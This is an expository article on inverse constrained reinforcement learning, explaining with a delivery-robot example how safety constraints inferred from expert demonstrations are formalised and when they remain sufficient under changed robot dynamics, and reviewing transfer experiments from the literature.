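# When constraints inferred from demonstrations still hold under new dynamics

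## What it means to infer a constraint and move it to new dynamics

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an unstated rule from the behaviour of an expert who obeys it. The learning program has the expert's goal and recordings of the expert pursuing it. Where the expert passes up a better way of reaching the goal, the program assigns a penalty to that way, and engineers can then train a new agent to keep the penalty low. People use these methods when a safety rule is hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the gap a driver leaves when merging onto a highway, which can be smaller in slow, dense traffic and has to be larger in bad weather.

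Copying an expert in the same setting doesn't require inferring a constraint, but a constraint becomes useful when the dynamics change, for example when the robot gets different wheels or drives on a newly polished floor. The practical question is when a constraint inferred under one set of dynamics is still correct under another, and still enough to keep the agent safe.

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a mail room to an office. The corridor is the quickest route, at 4 steps, but it crosses a wet patch of floor. The lobby route takes 6 steps and includes a ramp. A third route goes through a storeroom and takes 12 steps. The robot gets 14 points for delivering a parcel and loses one for each step, so the routes score 10, 8 and 2. An experienced operator steers the robot and always goes through the lobby. The learning program has the point values and the recorded trips, but no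 information about the wet patch.

### The decision problem and its constraint

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the robot's positions), a set of actions (its moves), a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a transition law P(s'|s,a), the probability of landing in state s' after that action. The transition law is also called the dynamics. The action "forward" always moves the operator's robot one cell forward, but with worn tyres it might do so with probability 0.9 and slide the robot sideways with probability 0.1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is the expected sum of γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) over time steps t, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. We can ignore discounting for the robot because its trips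 are short.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s,a) and a threshold ε. The agent must maximise its return while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below ε. Suppose entering the wet patch has a cost of 1. The constraint is hard if ε = 0, so the robot may never touch the water. Setting ε = 0.25 makes the constraint soft, and the robot may use the corridor on one trip in four. Liu and colleagues note that a soft constraint can even allow a very high-cost state if the agent reaches it rarely enough.

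One more quantity does a lot of work in this field. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

A policy's total cost is the sum of each pair's frequency times its cost, divided by 1 − γ. Replacing costs with rewards gives the policy's return. For a given policy and starting point, the transition law affects these totals only through ρ. New tyres therefore change a policy's total cost even though the cost function stays the same.

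### Turning a limit into a price

Most algorithms do not handle the limit directly. They choose a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and maximise the return of r − λc, as if each unit of cost carried a price. For any λ, the quantity

d(λ) = max over π of [ return(π) − λ(cost(π) − ε) ]

is at least as large as the best return the constrained problem allows. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes d(λ) smallest. If that smallest value equals the true constrained optimum, the problem has zero duality gap.

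If the robot takes the corridor with probability p and the lobby otherwise, its return is 8 + 2p and its expected cost is p. With ε = 0.25, the best it can do is p = 0.25, for a return of 8.5. The dual function is 8 + max(0, 2 − λ) + 0.25λ, which is smallest at λ = 2, where it also equals 8.5. This value of the multiplier means that each extra unit of cost budget would raise the return by two points.

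Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the agreement holds generally, given bounded rewards and costs and Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that meets the constraint with some slack. Although return is not a concave function of the policy, it is linear in the occupancy measure, and any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Mixing two policies in this way mixes their returns and costs in the same proportion, so the best return is a concave function of the budget and, with Slater's condition, the duality gap is zero. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a lemma in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) caps the multiplier at 1 divided by the slack, so a constraint that policies can barely meet may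 have a very large multiplier.

Hard constraints fall outside this theorem. If costs are never negative, no policy can have a total cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails. But with finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear programme in the occupancy measure, and linear programmes have no duality gap as long as some policy meets the constraint. With ε = 0, any Lagrange multiplier above 2 keeps the robot out of the corridor.

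Equal values do not guarantee equal behaviour, however. At λ = 2 the soft-constrained robot scores 8 by either route after the penalty, so "always take the corridor" maximises r − λc just as well as the correct one-in-four mixture. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the penalised reward at the best multiplier, but that the penalised problem may have other solutions that break the constraint. In their example, an agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in another. With any fixed weights, either the agent neglects a required region or every policy scores the same. They also point out that the right multipliers depend on the transition probabilities, so a multiplier that is right in one environment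 may be wrong in another.

### From behaviour to a cost

ICRL runs this problem backwards. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a solution as any cost function under which the expert's policy is optimal in the resulting CMDP. The reward and the threshold are given and the cost is the unknown. (Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has no given reward and tries to recover one.)

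In the robot example, the inference starts by solving the problem with no constraint. The best policy takes the corridor and earns 10 points, but the recorded operator takes the lobby and earns 8. If the operator is competent and wants the points, the corridor must contain something that the constraint excludes. The next step is to add a cost there and solve the problem again. The new best policy takes the lobby, which matches the recordings, so the search can stop. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same situation with a cartoon of two bridges and a lion on the shorter one. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion, so the agent can infer the danger only from the expert's detour.

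The detour does not show which part of the corridor the operator was avoiding. A cost on the water explains the recordings, but a cost on the dry cell just before it, on the whole corridor, or on every cell the operator never entered explains them equally well. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. The set of all costs that explain the recordings is the feasible cost set, and an algorithm that returns a single answer needs a further principle to choose one.

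### The fewest constraints that explain the data

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the principle that much later work builds on. They model the expert as noisily optimal, so each trajectory that the constraint allows has probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Forbidding a set C of state-action pairs removes some trajectories and scales up the probability of the rest. Because the reward and the demonstrations are fixed, C can raise the likelihood of the data only by removing trajectories. The best C therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

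Of the robot's three routes, an unconstrained expert would choose the corridor with probability 0.88, the lobby with 0.12 and the storeroom with 0.0003. The chance of all ten recorded trips using the lobby would then be about six in ten billion. Forbidding one corridor cell raises that chance to about 98 per cent.

Taken literally, the rule would forbid everything the expert never did, because that always gives the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy procedure that adds one state, action or feature of the environment at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability. At each stage, the constraints chosen so far remove at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove. The procedure stops when the next addition barely improves the match between predicted and observed trajectories, measured by Kullback–Leibler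 divergence (how far one probability distribution lies from another). For the robot, forbidding the corridor cell lowers the divergence by about 2.1. Forbidding the storeroom would lower it by a further 0.0025, far below the stopping value of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their reported runs, so the storeroom stays open. If the storeroom is unsafe, the method has missed a real constraint, and more recordings of the same trip would not reveal it.

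In tests, the algorithm both missed real constraints and inferred false ones. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, every constraint it selected was real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move even without the ban. From recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of a room, the algorithm found the obstacle but left some of its cells unmarked and marked three places that were free. In the grid, fewer demonstrations or a looser stopping threshold produced more false constraints.

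The probability model is exact only when each action has one certain outcome. Scobee and Sastry offer it as an approximation for random transitions, good when chance has little effect on the expert's behavior. Later methods for random environments use a different entropy that treats the agent's choices as random and the outcomes as given.

### Three nested optimisations

Checking cells one by one becomes hopeless when positions and speeds are continuous. Later methods represent the cost by a neural network and search for it with an objective that Yue and colleagues write in three layers:

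max over c, max over λ, min over π of [ J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

Here π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, f) is the discounted total of f under π. The innermost step trains a policy to maximize the reward minus λ times the cost. The middle step raises λ while that policy incurs more cost than the expert. The outermost step shifts cost towards places that the trained policy visits and the expert avoids. After the innermost step, the bracket can't be above zero, since π could always copy the expert, and it is zero when the expert is optimal for the penalized reward. For the robot, the bracket starts at 8 − 10 = −2, and a cost of 1 on the wet patch with λ = 2 brings it to zero.

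Anwar and colleagues train a classifier that gives each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1 for how permissible it is, and use 1 minus that number as the cost. Training raises the number along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the current policy's, while an extra term favours permissiveness to limit unnecessary constraints. Other researchers merge the multiplier λ and the cost c into a single correction to the reward, which makes the expert appear optimal without an explicit constraint and removes one layer of optimization.

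In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) say the layered approach still requires heavy computation, involves unsafe exploration during training, and offers few guarantees that the recovered constraint is accurate. They instead fit a dynamics model to the expert's transitions, infer the constraint through that model, and analyse how errors in the model distort the result. The dynamics therefore affect both the inference in the source environment, where the expert acted, and what the constraint does in the target environment, where someone reuses it.

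### Four questions inside "does it transfer?"

People ask whether a learned constraint transfers as if that were one question. It is at least four, and the answers can differ.

The cost inferred for the robot may well not be the true one. Forbidding any cell that only the corridor route uses removes the same probability, so likelihood can't separate the wet cell from its dry neighbours, and an arbitrary tie-break decides. Choosing a dry cell by mistake has no consequences in the source building, because blocking any of those cells closes the corridor. But in a building with a side door that opens directly onto the wet cell, the robot can still enter that cell when only a dry neighbour is forbidden.

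An inferred constraint is sufficient if every policy that obeys it in the target also obeys the true one. For hard constraints, this holds under any transition law if the inferred forbidden set contains the whole true one. Suppose the true rule also bars the storeroom, which has loose cables on the floor, but the inferred rule covers only the wet patch. A new robot has small wheels and gets up the lobby ramp on one attempt in eight, so its lobby trip now averages 13 steps and earns 1 point. The storeroom trip still earns 2, so the robot obeys its inferred constraint and drives over the cables. Neither the scoring nor the true rule has changed. Matching the expert in the source had shown only that the best policy under the inferred constraint was safe there, which is much weaker than sufficiency.

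A constraint can also forbid behaviour that is safe in the target, usually because there is too little data. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) ran a greedy likelihood search on 20 trajectories from two simulated experts in a 6-by-6 grid. The search correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it marked several harmless tiles too, which neither expert had any reason to visit. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also describe the opposite danger, that an agent unsure about an unvisited region may cross it anyway if the reward there is high. Another possible cause of over-restriction is the expert's own machine. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover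 the states from which that machine could no longer avoid failure, so a robot with better brakes would keep too wide a margin.

An inferred constraint may be impossible for any policy to satisfy under new dynamics. Scobee and Sastry call a state empty if the constraint permits no action in it. When outcomes are certain, they also forbid every action that leads into an empty state, and repeat until nothing changes. When outcomes are random, every action may risk violating the constraint. If every move from the mail room has a one per cent chance of sliding onto a forbidden cell, and so does standing still, no policy meets a threshold of zero. Liu and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to permit an action as long as its chance of reaching a forbidden state stays below a chosen level. Anwar and colleagues met a version of the problem without any change of environment. Their network never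 outputs a cost of exactly zero, so a threshold of zero would exclude every policy, and they use a very small positive threshold instead.

Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. A constraint that forbids everything is sufficient, because no policy can obey it, let alone obey it and do harm. The true cost with its true threshold is sufficient and never over-restrictive, but in some target environments no policy can satisfy it. A useful transferred constraint need not be the true one, but it must be sufficient, allow at least one policy, and leave the robot enough freedom to keep delivering parcels.

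### A new transition law is not a new reward

Yue and colleagues allow the source and target to differ in the reward, the transition law and the true cost. If the true cost differs, the expert was obeying a different rule from the one that applies in the target, so there is little reason to expect the expert's rule to help there. Changes in the reward and changes in the transition law are easy to confuse, but they have different effects.

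Whether a policy satisfies a constraint depends on the cost, the threshold, the starting states and the transition law, but not on the reward. A new reward therefore can't make a sufficient constraint insufficient or a satisfiable one impossible to satisfy. It can only expose an existing gap in the constraint by giving the agent a reason to go somewhere it previously ignored. For example, if someone placed a second parcel in the storeroom, the robot would reach the cables even with its wheels unchanged.

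A new transition law can expose holes in the same way, as the ramp did, and it also changes the cost of policies the agent already uses. A robot that uses the corridor on one trip in five has an expected cost of 0.2, which is within the soft limit of 0.25. On slippery wheels it slides back and enters the wet patch twice per crossing, which raises its expected cost to 0.4. The same policy now breaks the limit, even though the cost function is correct.

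Experiments often don't separate a change in dynamics from a change in reward. Yue and colleagues observe that most earlier work applied inferred constraints only in the environment where they were inferred, leaving transfer largely unexplored. Anwar and colleagues, however, report successful transfer to new agents that "may have different morphologies and/or reward functions". A new body changes the transition law. If the goal changes too, a low violation count may mean that the constraint holds under the new dynamics, or just that the new goal never takes the agent near the danger.

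## Robot experiments: new bodies, new objects and new rooms

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues ran one transfer test that changed only the robot's body and another that changed its body and its goal. Other researchers have since repeated both tests.

### A forbidden region for three bodies

The expert in Anwar and colleagues' experiment was the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state variables and eight motor commands. Its reward depends on the distance it covers in any direction. The Ant walks backwards more easily than forwards, so they put the forbidden region behind it, where x < −3. They gave the learning program 45 recordings of an expert that stayed out of this region.

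They then trained two new agents under the learned constraint. The first was the Ant with two legs disabled by fixing the torque on their motors at zero. The reward and state variables stayed the same, so only the transition law changed. The second was the Point, a much simpler robot rewarded for moving counter-clockwise in a circle 10 units from the origin, so both the body and the reward changed. About two-fifths of that circle lies beyond x = −3, so following the new reward would take the Point into the forbidden region. If the learned constraint had wrongly allowed much of that region, the violation count should have been high.

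For comparison, they built two simpler methods. One was a binary classifier trained to distinguish the expert's runs from an unconstrained agent's. The other adapted generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier and a policy train against each other. This second method added log ζ(s,a) to the known reward, where ζ is a permissibility score like the one in their own method, so a state-action pair with ζ close to zero received a very large penalty.

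On the original Ant, the method of Anwar and colleagues and the adversarial baseline both reached the expert's level, while the binary classifier did much worse. After the transfer, only agents with the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method performed like an expert, averaged over five training runs. Agents under either baseline's constraint committed no violations, but they earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though the test ended every episode at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines' constraints forbade too much. Violation counts alone would not have revealed this problem, and the adversarial baseline's good performance on the original Ant did not predict it.

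The two transfers also differ in what the constraint could depend on. The Point has no legs, so a network that takes the Ant's full state as input can't run on it. Anwar and colleagues therefore retrained the constraint on the Ant's recordings, using only the x and y coordinates as inputs, which removed everything specific to the Ant by hand. The broken Ant has the same variables as the healthy one and needed no retraining, so it is the better test of whether the program had picked out position by itself.

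In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated both transfers with ten training runs each. Their method uses causal entropy, a measure of randomness suited to environments with random outcomes. On both new bodies, it did slightly better than the method of Anwar and colleagues in reward and violations, and far better than the adversarial baseline and a variational method. Disabling the Ant's legs greatly reduced its reward, which reached roughly 3,000 in the plots, compared with 7,338 for the same method's best setting on the healthy Ant. But these simulated robots have deterministic dynamics, so the transfers didn't test causal entropy's supposed advantage.

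The adversarial baseline was too cautious in the 2021 experiment and had no violations, but in Baert and colleagues' runs it did much worse than the leading methods on violations as well. The same method can apparently be either too cautious or not cautious enough, perhaps because of training details.

Both papers report these transfers as curves. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) gives figures for a similar transfer, from a Point to a robot called Doggo, although the cost was learned from feedback on behaviour and not from demonstrations. The experimenters left information about the agent's body out of the cost, froze the learned cost, and trained Doggo from scratch. In a circling task, Doggo earned a return of 2.00 with the transferred cost and 2.69 with the true one, with violation rates of 0.18 and 0.63 per cent respectively. In a goal-reaching task with a cost limit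 of 40, it earned a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3 with the transferred cost, and 1.45 at 40.9 with the true one. In both tasks, the transferred cost kept Doggo at least as safe but reduced its return, which suggests that it was slightly too restrictive.

### Taking the old goal out of the constraint

A learned constraint can also include parts of the expert's goal. If a robot carries a tray to the right in every recording, a program might penalize positions on the left because the expert never went there. A new goal on the left would then look dangerous.

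Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to prevent this. Their method, transferable constraint learning, doesn't need the expert's exact reward. It fits an overall reward r to the demonstrations, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does, and splits it into two parts:

r = r_p + r_c

The task part r_p may use only features that the user has chosen, such as the positions of the tray and the goal. Using only these features, the program looks for the task reward whose policy is closest to the policy for r, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. The task part then explains as much of the behaviour as it can. The remainder is r_c, and the program treats −r_c as the cost. For a new task, the user supplies a new r_p and keeps the cost. The cost limit is the highest cost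 of any single step in the demonstrations, so every demonstrated step is within it.

They tested this in three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations for each:

- In tray-carrying, the robot pushes and tilts a tray to bring an object to a goal, and the object may not lean more than 15 degrees. The demonstrations used a bar. The tests used three types of object in 6,000 environments, half of them with starts and goals like those in the demonstrations and half with random ones.
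- In wall-following, a point has to reach a goal while staying between 0.1 and 0.15 units from a wall. The tests used 100 new wall shapes.
- In wiping, a bar has to press on curved ground with a force of at least 0.8 on its way to a goal. The tests used 100 new curves.

The robot's body stayed the same throughout, but a new object still changes the transition law because it responds differently when the tray moves. A new wall also changes the law, because the state includes the distance to the wall. A step that keeps this distance constant along a straight stretch will change it along a bend.

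In all three tasks, the method had the lowest violation rate of the six that Jang and colleagues compared. Its success rate in tray-carrying reached 89.1 per cent. With the two unfamiliar objects, it outperformed the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72 per cent, even though that method had a predefined task reward. Three of the baselines performed similarly to each other when starts and goals resembled those in the demonstrations, but performed much worse with new objects.

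A separate test may help explain this result. In 100 random reaching environments, Jang and colleagues measured the correlation between each inferred constraint and the true task reward. It was near zero for their own method and high for the baselines, whose constraints still contained much of the old task, as in the tray example above.

They also used a real arm, the Franka Emika Panda. After 16 demonstrations with a bar, it carried the bar and an unfamiliar T-shaped object without large tilts. It also moved a ball along a new curved wall, using a policy trained in simulation. They gave no success rates for these tests. Learning also involved accidents, since the tray rig included a motor that put the object back whenever it tipped past 90 degrees.

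### Rules about order

Some rules, such as "keep away from blue until you have reached green", depend on what has already happened. If the state doesn't record whether the agent has reached green, no cost on individual state-action pairs can express this rule, because the same step into blue is forbidden before the agent reaches green and allowed afterwards.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers such rules as formulas in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Its method, inverse logic-constraint learning, alternates between two steps, following *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). First, a genetic algorithm builds formulas from simple comparisons, such as "distance to red is greater than θ", and recombines the best ones. A formula scores higher the more runs of earlier policies it rejects, but it scores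 zero if it rejects even one demonstration. Long formulas lose points. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the highest-scoring formula. This requires adding to the state a record of how far the run has progressed through the formula.

The tests kept the same robot but changed its surroundings. In two navigation tasks, the program learned from 20 demonstrations. One task was to always avoid red regions and to avoid blue ones until reaching green. The other was to visit red, green and blue in that order. The test rooms were one and a half times as large, and their coloured regions differed in number, size and position. In a wiping task, a roller had to press on the ground between two points and avoid contact elsewhere, and the test surfaces had different curves. In the last task, a gripper had to slide a thin peg into a shallow hole while keeping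 the right contacts. The holes were tilted by at most 10 degrees in the demonstrations, and by 45 and 90 degrees in both directions in the tests.

Cho and colleagues compared inverse logic-constraint learning with five other methods, including transferable constraint learning and the method of Anwar and colleagues. In the new environments, each of the five broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, with one exception. In the wiping task, a hierarchical imitation method broke it less often because its roller often got stuck at the starting point. Inverse logic-constraint learning had the lowest violation rate in every task, but its rate in the peg task was still 63.3 per cent.

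Most of that figure may not come from the constraint. It counts a whole run as a violation if even one step breaks the rule, and the measured violations were small. Cho and colleagues also blame their training method, which penalises violations but still lets the policy accept some in exchange for reward. To separate errors in the constraint from errors in training, they took one learned formula per task, collected 1,000 runs that obeyed it in the new environments, and checked these against the true rule. This is close to a direct test of sufficiency. They found violations of the true rule in 11.2 per cent of the peg runs, none of the wiping runs, and 1.3 per cent of the runs with the "until green" rule.

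The ordering task did worst, at 18.5 per cent, and its learned formula may explain why. The formula requires "eventually blue, until green" to hold until the agent reaches red. Under the usual definition of "until", a run that starts inside the red region satisfies this immediately, without ever visiting green or blue. The formula also counts red as reached at a distance of 0.061, while the true rule requires less than 0.06, so an agent that turns back between those two distances wrongly passes. Both errors were in the formula from the start and are unrelated to the new dynamics. The demonstrations gave the program no reason to correct them.

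A real Panda arm later used a constraint learned in simulation to insert pegs into holes tilted at 90, 60 and −25 degrees. Each setting took four more hours of policy training, so the arm still had to learn how to satisfy the constraint in the new position.

### How much the choice of variables explains

The main transfers look quite different, but the true rules have something in common.

| Experiment | What changed | Reward | Variables in the true rule |
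|---|---|---|---|
| Ant to Point | Whole body | New | Position |
| Ant to broken Ant | Two motors disabled | Same | Position |
| Tray-carrying | Object, start and goal | Same form, new goal | Object's tilt |
| Wall-following | Shape of the wall | Same | Distance to the wall |
| Wiping (2023) | Shape of the ground | Same | Contact force |
| Navigation | Size of the room; number, size and place of regions | Same | Distances to regions, and their order |
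| Wiping (2025) | Shape of the ground | Same | Contact force and position along the path |
| Peg insertion | Tilt of the hole | Same | Peg's angle to the hole, distances to hole and gripper |

Every rule uses quantities that mean the same thing before and after the change. The line x = −3 is in the same place for an Ant and a Point, and a peg's angle to its hole is still meaningful when someone tilts the hole. The new transition law affects how an agent reaches a forbidden state but not which states are forbidden. Since the experimenters trained a new policy in each target environment, the agent could find its own way to comply.

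In the tray task, whether a learned rule still holds for a new object can depend on whether it limits the tray's angle or the object's. An object resting on a slowly tilting tray tips over when the tangent of the tilt exceeds half the width of its base divided by the height of its centre of mass. If that ratio is one third, the object falls at about 18 degrees, and if it is one fifth, at about 11. If a program learned from the first object that the tray must stay within 15 degrees, the rule would allow tilts at which the second object falls. A rule that the object itself must stay within 15 degrees still holds, because a fall breaks it. An agent that practises with the new object under this rule can learn to hold the tray flatter. While the object rests flat on the tray, the two angles are nearly identical, so safe demonstrations barely distinguish the rules, and only runs in which the object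 falls can do so clearly.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* makes a similar point about learned rewards. Arguments that these rewards transfer often assume features that don't depend on the dynamics, and a program that works from the raw state isn't guaranteed to have them. The idea of choosing the features predates the Ant experiment. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) showed that their method could learn constraints in a feature space and that it generalised across system dynamics. The method guarantees that whatever it marks as unsafe is unsafe, which protects against over-restriction, but it can miss dangers. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead build a set of provably safe behaviour.

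Some rules may have no body-independent version to learn. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) shares predictions across robots but sets safety limits separately for each one, because stopping distance, footprint, joint limits and the slopes a robot can cross all depend on the robot. *CrossSafe* (2026) deals with collisions of any part of the body, where the same command to the hand can be safe for one robot and unsafe for another, so its safety filter takes a description of the robot as an input. After training on four two-armed robots, the filter reduced the collision rate on a fifth that it had never controlled.

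A robot with a new body may struggle to satisfy a constraint even when the constraint's meaning hasn't changed. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) used constraints that people specified, so none had to be inferred. The experimenters replaced one robot arm with another, an FR3, and changed only the robot model in the motion-planning software. The new arm succeeded in 75 per cent of trials without the extra constraints and 68 per cent with them. It struggled most with a coffee machine, which it opened in 4 of 10 constrained trials because its thicker links had trouble getting through the slim handle.

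The right variables help a great deal, but they can't be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues gave every method the same features related to the true rule, and the baselines still failed almost everywhere. In the Point experiment, agents under the baselines' constraints stayed safe by giving up most of the task. A program also has to keep the old goal out of the constraint, avoid banning places merely because the expert never went there, and use a form of constraint that can express the rule. The broken Ant experiment shows that the inputs don't always need pruning by hand, at least when the new body keeps the old one's variables.

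### Failures that these tests would have missed

In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot learns to avoid four cups and still avoids them when given new starting points and goals. This is a reasonable test of whether the program found the cups, but it could not reveal failures caused by new dynamics because the robot and its dynamics stayed the same.

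The Ant experiments did change the dynamics, and they could have exposed a learned constraint that was too wide, had holes, or depended on how a healthy Ant walks. But they couldn't have shown the correct rule changing with the body, because the experimenters had defined that rule as a line on the floor, valid for any body. The Point tests were easier still, because a constraint on x and y couldn't include anything about the Ant's legs. The same was true of the transfer to Doggo. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Baert and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly use simple constraints, often on location, and that their method doesn't guarantee safety when an agent strays far from the optimal path.

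Neither Jang and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues changed the robot, so their results provide little evidence about new bodies. Their real-robot trials show that transfer is possible, but a handful of successes can't rule out a failure rate of, say, one in ten.

A more demanding test would give the new robot the same floor plan but much weaker brakes, so that it had to start slowing down earlier to avoid the same forbidden region. If the program had learned only the region, a newly trained agent could learn the larger margin. If the program had learned the region plus the first robot's margin, the constraint would allow states from which the second robot couldn't stop in time. A successful transfer between agile robots wouldn't show which constraint the program had learned, because the two are nearly identical when the first robot can stop almost instantly.

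## Which cost functions the demonstrations allow

Recordings of one robot usually fit more than one constraint, and in a small enough problem we can list them all. Suppose the delivery robot works in a building with four states: the mail room, the lobby, the storeroom and the office. From the mail room, it can take the corridor straight to the office, or go to the lobby or the storeroom. From either of those, it can only go to the office, where the trip ends. With γ = 0.5, a reward or cost one step later counts half. The corridor gives an immediate reward of 10, the step from the lobby to the office gives 16, and the step from the storeroom to the office gives 4. From the mail room, the corridor, lobby and storeroom routes are therefore worth 10, 8 and 2, as before, and the operator again goes through the lobby.

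The reward advantage Aʳ(s,a) is how much more reward an agent gets by taking action a in state s instead of the expert's action, if it follows the expert's policy afterwards. It is +2 for the corridor, 0 for the lobby and −6 for the storeroom. An action is tempting if its reward advantage is positive, so only the corridor is tempting here.

### Three conditions on a cost

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the feasible cost set with two quantities. Vᶜ(s) is the expected discounted cost of following the expert from state s. Qᶜ(s,a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and follows the expert from then on. A cost function c belongs to the set if it meets three conditions in every state:

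1. If the expert takes the action, Qᶜ(s,a) = Vᶜ(s).
2. If the expert doesn't take the action and it is tempting, Qᶜ(s,a) > Vᶜ(s).
3. If the expert doesn't take the action and it isn't tempting, Qᶜ(s,a) ≤ Vᶜ(s).

The condition on tempting actions follows from the expert's competence. If the corridor cost no more than the lobby, the operator could switch to it and earn two more points. With a soft constraint, an expert who passes up a tempting action must also have used the whole budget, because otherwise it could sometimes take that action and still stay within the limit.

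The conditions assume either that the constraint is hard, or that it is soft and the expert never randomises. This excludes many experts with soft constraints, including the earlier robot that took the corridor on one trip in four.

In the four-state building, under a hard constraint with nonnegative costs, the operator's own trips have zero cost, so Vᶜ is zero everywhere. The corridor must have a positive cost, which can be any size, and every other action must have zero cost.

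The conditions also apply in states that the expert never visits, so they assume that someone knows what the expert would do there. Recorded trips rarely show this, but knowing it would help a lot, for example by settling the earlier confusion between the wet cell and the dry cell in front of it. An operator who found the robot on the dry cell would turn back, so stepping onto that cell brings no extra reward and gets no cost. Driving on into the water would bring more reward than turning back, so that step gets the cost.

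### The true cost can fail the test

Suppose again that the true rule also bars the storeroom with the loose cables. The corridor and the storeroom then each have a true cost of 1. The operator's lobby trips are still the best possible under this rule. But the storeroom isn't tempting, and its cost of 1 is higher than the operator's cost of 0, so the true cost violates the condition on untempting actions and isn't in the feasible cost set.

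Yue and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that the condition on untempting actions comes from an extra requirement in their definition, which admits only costs that raise the expected cost of as few state-action pairs as possible. Optimality alone cannot justify the condition, because under a hard constraint any cost on an untempting action leaves the expert optimal. The 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues defines feasible costs only by whether the expert is optimal, but it keeps all three conditions. The true cost of the storeroom is therefore feasible under that paper's definition even though it fails the paper's conditions.

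In the 2024 paper, Yue and colleagues tested six exploration strategies in four gridworlds and scored how much the inferred constraints overlapped with the true ones. In two of the gridworlds the score settled below the maximum of 1, and they explain that the missing constraints didn't affect what the expert did. The agents still matched the expert because the gridworlds didn't change. The robot with small wheels drove over the cables because its dynamics differed from the expert's.

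The 2024 paper's informal explanation says that a different route with the same reward as the expert's must break the constraint, but the formal conditions allow such a route to have no extra cost. The formal version seems right, since an expert with two equally good safe routes has to pick one of them.

### The explicit form

The conditions lead to a formula for every cost in the set. By definition, Qᶜ is the immediate cost plus the discounted future cost, so c = Qᶜ − γPVᶜ. The conditions say that Qᶜ − Vᶜ has the same sign as Aʳ, or is zero where the action isn't tempting, so it can be written as Aʳ times some number ζ ≥ 0. Putting the two together gives

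c = Aʳζ + (E − γP)V

Here ζ(s,a) is a separate multiplier for each state-action pair, and it must be above zero for tempting actions. V(s) is the expert's expected discounted cost from state s. The operator E copies V(s) to every action in state s, and PV is the expected value of V at the next state. For one state-action pair, the second term is V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s'), summed over next states s'. This is potential shaping, which is also applied to rewards. With a hard constraint, V is zero, so the term disappears.

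Suppose the example has a budget instead of the cables and the water, and the cost measures how much the robot disturbs people. A corridor trip has cost 3, a lobby trip 1 and a storeroom trip 0, and the limit is 1. The operator's lobby trips reach this limit, so V(mail room) = 1. The formula gives 2ζ + 1 for the corridor, which is 3 when ζ = 1, and −6ζ + 1 for the storeroom, which is 0 when ζ = 1/6.

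The lobby route has two steps, and either could account for its cost of 1. Entering the lobby may cost 1 because the robot disturbs visitors. Or entering may cost nothing, and the noise of driving up the ramp may cost 2, which counts half because it comes one step later. The formula covers both cases, with V(lobby) = 0 in the first and V(lobby) = 2 in the second.

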